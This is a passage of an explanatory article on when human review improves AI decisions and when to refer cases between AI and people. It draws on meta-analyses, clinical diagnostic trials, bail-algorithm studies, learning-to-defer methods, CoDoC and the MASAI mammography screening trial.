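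The pair can therefore be judged by two standards. The lower one is to beat the person alone, and the higher one is to beat whichever of the two does better alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy. The lower standard is enough where the law requires a human decision, because the AI alone is not an option. Where the choice is open, the clinic should use the higher one. If the pair does worse than the AI alone, the radiologists are adding errors on balance. The clinic may still want them for other reasons, such as patients' trust, but it should know how many more errors to expect.

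### When a second opinion helps

Suppose that the AI gives the right answer with probability *a*, and that a person reviews every answer. She keeps a share *k* of the right answers and spoils the rest. She replaces a share *c* of the wrong answers with the right one. The accuracy of the two together is then

*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*

The pair beats the AI alone if this is greater than *a*. Subtracting *ak* from both sides gives (1 − *a*)*c* > *a*(1 − *k*), which means that she must rescue more answers than she spoils. Dividing by 1 − *a* gives the share of the AI's errors that she has to correct:

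*c* > *a*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *a*)

Take a reviewer who keeps 95% of the AI's right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. Here is how she does over 1,000 cases with two different programs:

| | AI right in 90% of cases | AI right in 98% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she spoils | 45 | 49 |
| Wrong answers she rescues | 30 | 6 |
| Accuracy of the pair | 88.5% | 93.7% |
| Share of errors she must correct to match the AI | 45% | 245%, which is impossible |

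If she is right 80% of the time on her own, the pair in the first column meets the lower standard but fails the higher one. In the second column, she could correct all 20 of the AI's errors and the pair would still be less accurate than the AI alone. If a reviewer spoils one right answer in twenty, correcting every error can't make up for it once the AI's accuracy passes about 95.2%. She could still improve on the 98% program if she intervened less and still corrected 30% of its errors, but she would have to spoil fewer than six right answers in 1,000 cases.

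If she never swaps one wrong answer for another, the reviewer in the first column would accept about 92% of the AI's answers, the same rate as the officers who tested the British planning software. But she makes the results worse, so a high acceptance rate does not show that a person's checking helps.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, which a clinic should not do. If the 30 corrected errors were missed tumours and the 45 new errors were women called back for a needless test, the clinic might accept the trade-off. It can account for the difference by calculating *k* and *c* separately for women with and without cancer. Both figures also change with the radiologist's workload and with how the program presents its answers.

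### A hundred experiments, then several hundred more

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that had measured all three rates. They screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They put different tests on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

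On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large effect. They did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). In these experiments, AI usually helped people, but using only the better of the two would have been more accurate on average.

The result depended heavily on who was better alone. Where people beat the AI, the pairs did better than both by 0.46, but where the AI beat people, the pairs did worse than the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both results with the same design and the same kind of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

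The formula gives a minimum for how often those participants changed the AI's answers. With the birds, the pair was 17 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, which was wrong in 27% of cases, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. With the hotel reviews, the pair was four points less accurate than the AI alone, so people must have replaced at least 5% of its right answers with wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. A more accurate AI also leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change wrongly, which probably contributes to the result. The finding is awkward for human oversight, because organisations mostly want an AI for work that it does better than their staff.

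The results also depended on the kind of task. When participants chose among fixed options, the pairs scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pairs scored 0.19 above it. With only 34 comparisons, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers guess that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that an AI can take over. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person chose the final answer. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly change the results.

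These averages are a poor guide to any single workplace. About 98% of the variation between the results came from real differences between the experiments, and much of it remained unexplained after the researchers allowed for the type of task and the relative skill of people and AI. They also note that the tasks academics choose to study may not resemble those organisations face.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, which classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the exercise for generative AI, which includes chatbots. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers from 420 of them. The pairs beat people alone by 0.53. Only 54 experiments had also measured the AI alone, and in those the pairs scored 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Leaving out eight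 unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

Errors in an automated review can be hard for a reader to see. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI from a different company check another 30. The AI found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but it disagreed with 17% of the decisions on which papers to include, in cases where it could not open the full text. Even so, two almost entirely separate sets of studies, one gathered by people and one by machines, showed the same pattern.

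In the newer analysis, people gained more from the AI when it explained its answers, whereas the 2024 analysis found no effect from explanations. Pairs that divided the work between them also did better than pairs that didn't, by both standards. The team treats both findings as hypotheses because it tested many features without correcting for multiple comparisons, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

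### Doctors with diagnostic AI

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which GPT-4 alone scored much higher than doctors using it. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, as well as their usual references. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in marked both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4 and 76% for doctors with it, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

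The doctors gained almost nothing from having access to a tool that diagnosed better than they did. This may be partly because the researchers had refined their own prompts to GPT-4 over several rounds, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. The 92% also rests on three runs through six cases, and the plausible range for GPT-4's lead over the unaided doctors was 2 to 30 points.

Later trials have found more benefit to doctors, but little sign of complementarity. *AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI second opinions, describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026)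 pooled studies of this kind. Among the studies that measured rates for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, they found that the pairs did not consistently beat the AI. They regard the evidence as preliminary.

How much an AI seems to help also depends on what doctors without it are allowed to use. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors talk to simulated patients in 260 consultations. The doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with the AI and 62.3% without it. But the doctors without it could not look anything up, a restriction no real clinic would impose. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

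The ALLIANCE trial used a fairer comparison. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 doctors first diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases unaided and then tried again with either a certified AI tool or ordinary search tools. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search. Yesil Science treats the result as a warning against rapid, confident errors. The AI also saved time, since doctors using it took 94 seconds a case and those using search took 206, with about the same accuracy.

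Without the search group, the researchers might have credited the AI with an 11-point gain that doctors can get from any second look. Before-and-after studies run that risk. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, for example, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone, then again the same day with an AI's suggestions.

Beginners may have more to gain from AI help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model found the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. This is a very large gain over students working alone. However, we would expect the same result if the students mostly copied the model's answers, and then the student and model together would be unlikely to do better than the model alone.

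In the Spanish simulation, when the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference between the groups could be chance, but many of the AI's errors were ones that doctors also made without seeing its suggestion, perhaps because the symptoms were misleading. A reviewer can't correct a mistake that she would have made herself, so *c* depends on how far her errors differ from the AI's as well as on how carefully she checks.

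AI systems have begun to outscore doctors on tests of this sort. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran 150 simulated consultations in Polish, in which each participant had to question the patient before diagnosing. A system called Doctorina gave the right main diagnosis in 82% of them, and eight doctors did so in 57%. Graders also rated Doctorina's choice of tests and treatments higher. The study did not test doctors working with Doctorina. By the formula, doctors who kept 95% of its right answers would have to correct about 23% of its wrong ones to match its score.

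### A trial with patients in Nairobi

All of these experiments used written or simulated cases, but Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI with actual patients. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The clinics' tool, AI Consult, runs in the background and uses GPT-4o to check what the officer types into the patient's record. If a decision looks wrong or harmful, it shows a red alert, which the officer can ignore.

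Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave an AI decision support tool to 52 of 103 officers in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They already had evidence from about 40,000 visits to the same clinics that a nearly identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. This time they also followed patients for 14 days to see whether the treatment had failed.

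Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool's effect could be anywhere from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one. The trial suggests that a large benefit to patients is unlikely but a small one is possible.

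The officers' decisions did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* why this might barely show in patients' health. Many primary care patients would get better anyway, so even a clearly better decision often makes no measurable difference.

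A second reason may be that officers often didn't fully follow good advice. Experts examined the AI's advice in 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28%. Some officers may have had reasons the experts couldn't see, such as what a patient could afford, but such reasons are unlikely to explain most of the rest. In the formula, *k* seems to have been low for the problems the tool flagged as most serious.

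An average can also hide rare cases in which the tool matters a lot. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in events as rare as deaths and hospital admissions.

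The trial tested only the lower standard, because no clinic let the AI treat patients by itself. Computing for the tool cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it saved on antibiotics. For a clinic that has to keep a person in charge anyway, better decisions at that price may be reason enough to adopt it.

### Statistical rules, experts and the broken leg

The idea that a machine might predict better than an expert is much older than these systems. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The rules did as well as the experts or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found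 the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. Part of a rule's advantage is consistency, because it gives the same fact the same weight every time.

The classic objection, which Meehl himself raised, is that an expert should be able to improve on any rule that leaves out facts the expert knows. In his example, a rule predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning, so you should ignore the rule.

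Nobody disputes that broken-leg exceptions exist, but Meehl worried that experts would see them too often and make more mistakes by overruling the rule than they avoided. Testing this requires a setting where experts regularly overrule a rule and their success can be measured.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in an American city, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail while awaiting trial. By law, the judge may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores that risk from facts such as age and earlier arrests, then recommends release or detention. The judge also gets information that the algorithm doesn't use, including details of the charge and sometimes notes about homelessness or mental illness, any of which could show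 that the score is wrong for that defendant.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released over half of the defendants the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that judges were not rated worse just for being lenient.

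Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had released defendants at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, so the judges were probably not just concentrating on the worst kinds of misconduct.

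The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by spotting relevant facts that it didn't use. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who were similar on the facts it used, but they used the other information differently. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a case in which another released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.

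The court would struggle to pick out the skilled judges so that only they could override. They had similar years of experience and political affiliations to the others, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges are also mostly too imprecise to show who is good, even with hundreds of cases each. The researchers suggest teaching judges which outside facts are worth considering. A court could also ask judges to record the fact behind each override, and later check which kinds of fact were worth acting on.

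### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

The bail study needed complicated statistics because nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the court has results only for the people whom judges chose to release. This problem affects many comparisons between people and AI.

Suppose a judge detains a man with a low risk score because the notes show that he has threatened a witness. The algorithm would have released him. An analyst who tests the algorithm only on released defendants won't count the algorithm's mistake, because the judge detained him. The same gap in the data can hide a judge's mistakes, since no one can observe whether a detained man would have behaved well at home.

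Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way around this with data from New York City, where defendants come before strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. An algorithm then chose which of these defendants to jail as well, until the total jailed matched a strict judge's. By comparing the remaining crime with that under strict judges, they estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people. The method assumes that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants and that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting risk.

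Angelova and colleagues also relied on the chance assignment of judges. For each level of risk, they looked at how misconduct changed as judges released more people, and extended the trend to a judge who released everyone. They estimated that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if every defendant had been released. As a check, they dropped this extrapolation and assumed only that the jailed defendants might all have behaved well or all have offended. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anything from 0% to 98%.

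A screening clinic has the same difficulty, because it does biopsies only on women it calls back. To learn how many cancers its radiologists or its AI missed, it has to follow the other women at least until the next screening. A bank can lend small sums to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, to see whether they repay. An organisation that can do neither should be wary of any figure for the AI's accuracy, including the supplier's.

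### Hard cases and old models

Test cases are often harder than ordinary work. Goh and colleagues picked six cases from 105 and avoided simple ones. Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose cases that doctors tend to miss. Hard cases make sense for a stress test, but they can reverse the conclusion about whether people should check the AI.

The reviewer from the earlier example keeps 95% of the AI's right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. In a laboratory where the AI is right in 60% of cases, she raises accuracy to 69%. If she behaves the same way in a clinic where the same AI is right in 98% of everyday cases, she lowers accuracy to 93.7%. In practice, she would probably trust the AI more where it rarely fails, so she would spoil fewer right answers but let more wrong ones through.

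New models also come out faster than journals publish studies of them. The Nairobi trial and the Spanish simulation, which appeared in 2026, both used GPT-4o. The agents that read the papers for *AutoAnalysis* ran partly on GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the models most of those papers could have tested. Older trials probably understate how much a current model could help a doctor. They may also overstate how much the doctor adds, because a more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes to catch, and those that remain may be harder to recognise. A newer model might offset this by showing more clearly when it is unsure, but finding out which effect is larger would require a new measurement.

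That measurement gets harder as the AI improves, because a clinic can estimate *c* only by watching how its radiologists handle cases the AI got wrong. If the AI is right 98% of the time, 1,000 ordinary cases contain only about 20 errors. If the radiologists correct six of those 20, their true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The clinic could collect 5,000 cases to get about 100 errors. It could also add cases the AI is known to get wrong to the test, as long as it estimates *k* and *c* from the test and *a* from its ordinary patients.

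## Splitting the cases between the AI and people

With referral, a clinic can let the AI decide the scans it handles well and pass the rest to a radiologist. The AI then replaces the radiologist on some scans and, if it marks suspicious regions on those it passes on, assists her with the others. This can work better than having her review every scan because she can't overrule the AI's correct answers on scans she doesn't see. The difficulty is deciding which scans to pass on.

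### Where to draw the line

The clinic should refer a case when the expected loss from the AI's decision is greater than the expected loss from the person's decision plus the cost of her review. Write *p* for the probability that the AI is wrong about this case, *h* for the probability that the person would be wrong, *L* for the harm of a wrong decision and *r* for the cost of a review. The clinic refers the case if

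*pL* > *hL* + *r*

Dividing by *L* gives the threshold:

*p* > *h* + *r*/*L*

Suppose a wrong decision does harm worth 10,000, a person's review costs 50 and people are wrong in 4% of cases. The expected cost of a person's decision is then 400 for harm plus 50 for the review, or 450. If the AI's chance of error is *p*, the expected cost of its decision is 10,000*p*, which is more than 450 when *p* is above 4.5%. The AI should therefore decide a case where its chance of error is 3% and refer one where it is 8% to a person.

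The threshold depends much more on people's error rate than on their pay. Doubling the cost of a review would raise the threshold only to 5%, while doubling people's error rate would raise it to 8.5%. A clinic therefore needs a good estimate of how often its radiologists are wrong more than it needs exact staff costs.

For screening, the rule needs separate costs for missed cancers and false alarms. Let *q* be the probability that a woman has cancer. Say that a missed cancer costs 10,000 and a false alarm 500, and that a radiologist misses 20% of cancers and calls back 5% of healthy women. The clinic then has three options:

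| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The AI clears the woman | 10,000*q* |
| The AI calls her back | 500(1 − *q*) |
| A radiologist decides | 2,000*q* + 25(1 − *q*) + 50 |

Clearing a woman costs least when *q*, her chance of cancer, is below about 0.9%, and calling her back costs least when *q* is above about 17%. Between those values, a radiologist should decide. If a miss cost 50,000 instead of 10,000, the AI could clear only women whose chance of cancer was below about 0.2%. If both errors cost 10,000 and people made each of them 4% of the time, the AI would clear every woman with less than a 4.5% chance of cancer, which few screening programmes would accept.

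### Training the rule on people's mistakes

The basic rule is much older than current AI. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out that a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer when the probability that its best guess is right falls below a fixed level. That level depends on the cost of a rejection relative to the cost of an error. If an error costs 10,000 and handing the case over costs 450, the program should hand over any case where its chance of error is above 4.5%, the same threshold as before.

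Chow's rule assumes that every rejected case carries the same penalty, but people find some cases harder than others. If the AI has a 10% chance of error on a blurred image and radiologists have a 15% chance, the AI should keep the case even though its confidence is low. Learning to defer, which *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, accounts for this by training the referral rule on people's past decisions as well as on the right answers.

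Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions. A classifier gives an answer, and a rejector decides whether to use that answer or ask the expert. If *d* is 1 when the rejector refers a case and 0 when it doesn't, the loss on that case is

(1 − *d*) × (loss from the AI's answer) + *d* × (loss from the expert's answer)

Training adjusts a program in small steps, and most small steps don't change any answers, so a count of errors gives little guidance. Mozannar and Sontag replace the count with a smooth formula that leads to the same best rule in theory. The program has one output for each possible diagnosis and one for "refer". During training, it scores better for putting weight on the right diagnosis and, in cases that the expert got right, on "refer" as well.

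*Who Should Predict?* (2023) exposed a gap in the guarantee by proving that the formula can produce a split that makes errors even when the program could have learned one without any. It proposed a formula that avoids this. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) analysed how much accuracy a developer can lose by training the classifier first and the rejector afterwards. A program with limited capacity does better if it concentrates on the cases people handle less well, which it can do only if it learns both functions together.

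Later systems add a third choice. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes programs that choose between the AI alone, the expert alone and a joint decision.

### CoDoC, step by step

Hospitals usually can't retrain the AI products they buy, so they can't use methods that train the classifier and the rejector together. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and adds a small program that decides when to use it. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain the procedure:

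1. The hospital collects past cases, typically a few hundred. For each it records the AI's score between 0 (certainly no disease) and 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's opinion, and the truth from a biopsy or other follow-up. CoDoC doesn't need the images.
2. CoDoC estimates how accurate the AI and the clinicians are at each score. Few cases have exactly the same score, so it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores.
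3. The hospital chooses how much weight to give to finding disease and how much to avoiding false alarms.
4. With those weights, CoDoC calculates an "advantage function", which shows at which scores clinicians do better than the AI.
5. When a new case arrives, the AI scores it. If clinicians do better at that score, a clinician reads the image without the AI. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

The AI usually keeps the very low and very high scores and refers those in the middle, as in the three-option example above.

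Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a further opinion where needed. These readers caught 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the women without cancer, while the AI alone caught 64.9% and cleared 93.9%. When CoDoC assigned each case to either the AI or the usual double reading, the figures were 68.3% and 96.9%, and the average number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Google's headline result was a 25% cut in false alarms, but these percentages imply about 20%.

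The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records from Dhaka in Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of them but didn't help the two most accurate. To see whether any rule based on the AI's score could have helped those two, the researchers let CoDoC choose as many as ten separate score ranges in which to refer cases, and let it train on the test cases, which would normally invalidate the test. Even then, it hardly improved on the AI alone. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it sets up a referral system. If CoDoC gains nothing even when trained on the test cases, the hospital would need some other reason to refer cases by score.

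These results all come from simulations with historical data. The clinicians had read the images as part of their ordinary work, and nobody tested how well they would do if a machine sent them only the cases that were difficult for it.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The best evidence from live use comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with an AI program called Transpara (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

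Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations meant to fall at each score. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the image without them. A person made the decision for every woman, so the referral rule determined only how many people read each examination.

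| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

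The trial mainly measured interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. They tend to be aggressive, and a screening method that misses dangerous tumours will lead to more of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly did so, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though the researchers present these comparisons only as descriptive.

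Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment, but others may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. Results from later screening rounds would help to settle this.

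The trial can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. It also used one AI program, one type of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre.

### What the risk scores allow

An earlier safety analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how well the score sorted them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give these figures for the AI group:

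| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If the AI had cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7 by itself, radiologists would have had about two-thirds fewer readings to do, but screening would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers it found. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, so finding one of those six took around 100 hours of reading. A screening programme can consider whether radiologists would find more cancers, or help more patients, by spending those 100 hours elsewhere.

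The case for letting the AI call women back by itself is much weaker. The program flagged 490 examinations as the riskiest 1%, and these contained 136 of the cancers, more than half. Radiologists called back 189 of the 490 women, so 53 had a false alarm. If the AI had called back all 490, up to 354 would have had false alarms.

### Normal scans that no radiologist reads

Some companies already sell AI that clears scans without a human in the loop. ChestLink removes chest X-rays from the radiologists' list when it rates them as normal with high confidence, and it has European certification for autonomous use, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company Vara received certification in September 2026 for autonomous reports on normal mammograms in 32 European countries.

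*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a different program on 63,083 chest X-rays, taken at five British hospital sites over a year. The program's results did not affect patients' care. It rated 12,422 of the X-rays as normal, and expert review found 31 clinically significant misses. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% of all the X-rays, but the rate among those the program would have cleared is 0.25%, or one in 400. The second figure is the relevant one for a patient whose X-ray no radiologist will read.

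Radiologists miss abnormalities too. In a Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, an AI program flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while radiologists' reports had identified 72.3%. At that sensitivity, the program could clear only 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the study.

A later Danish study found that AI and radiologists also make different mistakes. When researchers set an AI program to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists had, its misses were more serious on average. The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, suggests in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. He concludes that an AI reporting alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the standard of care. When set to catch at least 98% of abnormal X-rays, the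 program could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable ones and made fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that the share of X-rays the AI could sort alone ranged from 15% to 99.8%. The highest figure comes from an Indian study of about a million X-rays, in which the AI missed a third of the abnormal ones. About 99.9% of the X-rays it cleared were still normal, because only 0.3% of all the X-rays were abnormal. A buyer should therefore ask what share of abnormal X-rays the AI clears, as well as how many of its "normal" reports are right.

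The review's strongest result is from a Moscow study, also led by Vasilev, in which an AI working on live data sorted 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones. The review's reconstructed figures show no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

### How the split goes wrong, and what people have tried

The threshold works only if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the AI estimates a 3% chance of error for a group of cases but is wrong in 8% of them. With the costs used earlier, it will keep cases that cost 800 each when a person could decide them for 450. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) presents a training method meant to make the confidence figures used for referral more accurate.

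A hospital that can't retrain its AI can compare the AI's scores with known outcomes among its own patients, as CoDoC does. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied their British mammography setup to a new group of American patients, the diagnostic AI became less accurate. They retrained only the referral rule, using local cases. The combination of AI and radiologists then did better than either alone, with 55% fewer readings.

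Retraining the rule corrects the AI's confidence on average, but it won't catch individual cases unlike the AI's training data. The AI may confidently label an image "normal" when it shows a rare disease or an unusual implant, and a rule based only on the score will let it through. One remedy is to check the image before using the AI's score. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents tools for this, which its developers tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. Such checks are likely to be better at catching poor images than rare diseases, which can appear on a good X-ray. The clinic also needs a default for cases the AI can't process. In MASAI, 368 examinations in the AI group got no score. Under the protocol, such cases were to go to ordinary double reading.

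To catch confident errors that get past these checks, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal. The sample has to be large, because at Storey and colleagues' rate of one significant miss in 400, 1,000 X-rays would contain only two or three misses.

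Referral also changes people's work. Nash and colleagues warn that if the AI removes the easy scans, radiologists will be left with subtle and complex ones, which could tire them and lead to more errors. The 4% error rate in the first example would then be an underestimate. If people are wrong in 10% of the cases they actually receive, the threshold rises from 4.5% to 10.5%, and the AI should keep many cases that it had been referring. A clinic can learn the real error rate only by measuring errors on referred cases once the system is running.

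Nash and colleagues propose more frequent breaks and mixing some normal scans back into the list, which would also limit the loss of practice on routine cases. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026) include fatigue in the rule that assigns cases. Their system tracks how many cases a person has handled and uses a fatigue curve from psychology to predict how her accuracy will change. It might refer a borderline case to her in the morning and handle a similar one itself in the afternoon. It beat earlier learning-to-defer methods on several datasets, but a hospital would still have to check whether the curves fit its own staff.

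Finally, a radiologist who knows that the AI has referred a scan may wrongly assume that it is abnormal. The program in the British silent trial rated 80% of X-rays as abnormal, but only 57% of those were. Mixing in random normal scans helps here too, because a scan's presence on the list is then weaker evidence that it is abnormal.

MASAI took the opposite approach and gave radiologists the exact risk score. Its designers wanted them to be more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones, to match how common cancer was in each group. The radiologists did not simply follow the score. Among the first 80,000 women, they called back 416 of the 2,875 who scored 10, or about one in seven, and the false-alarm rate was the same as without AI. Lång and colleagues still warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much if studies show it to be safe.

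## Making human approval a real check

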